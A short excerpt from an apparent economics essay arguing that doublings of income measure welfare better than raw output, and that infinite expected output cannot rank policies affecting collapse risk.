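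Output is also a poor measure of what people gain. An extra thousand dollars matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so economists often treat each doubling of income as equally valuable. Steady growth of 3 percent a year brings about 1.2 doublings between 2019 and 2047. A 5 percent chance of a millionfold rise, or about 20 doublings, adds about one more on average. This is a large addition, but it doesn't dominate the total as it does when gains are measured in output.

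Finally, an infinite expected value cannot help anyone choose between policies. Suppose one policy doubles the risk that civilisation collapses and another halves it, but both leave some chance of infinite output. Expected output is infinite under both, so they rank as equal. To choose between them, a planner has to compare how likely particular outcomes, including collapse, are under each policy, and how good or bad those outcomes would be.
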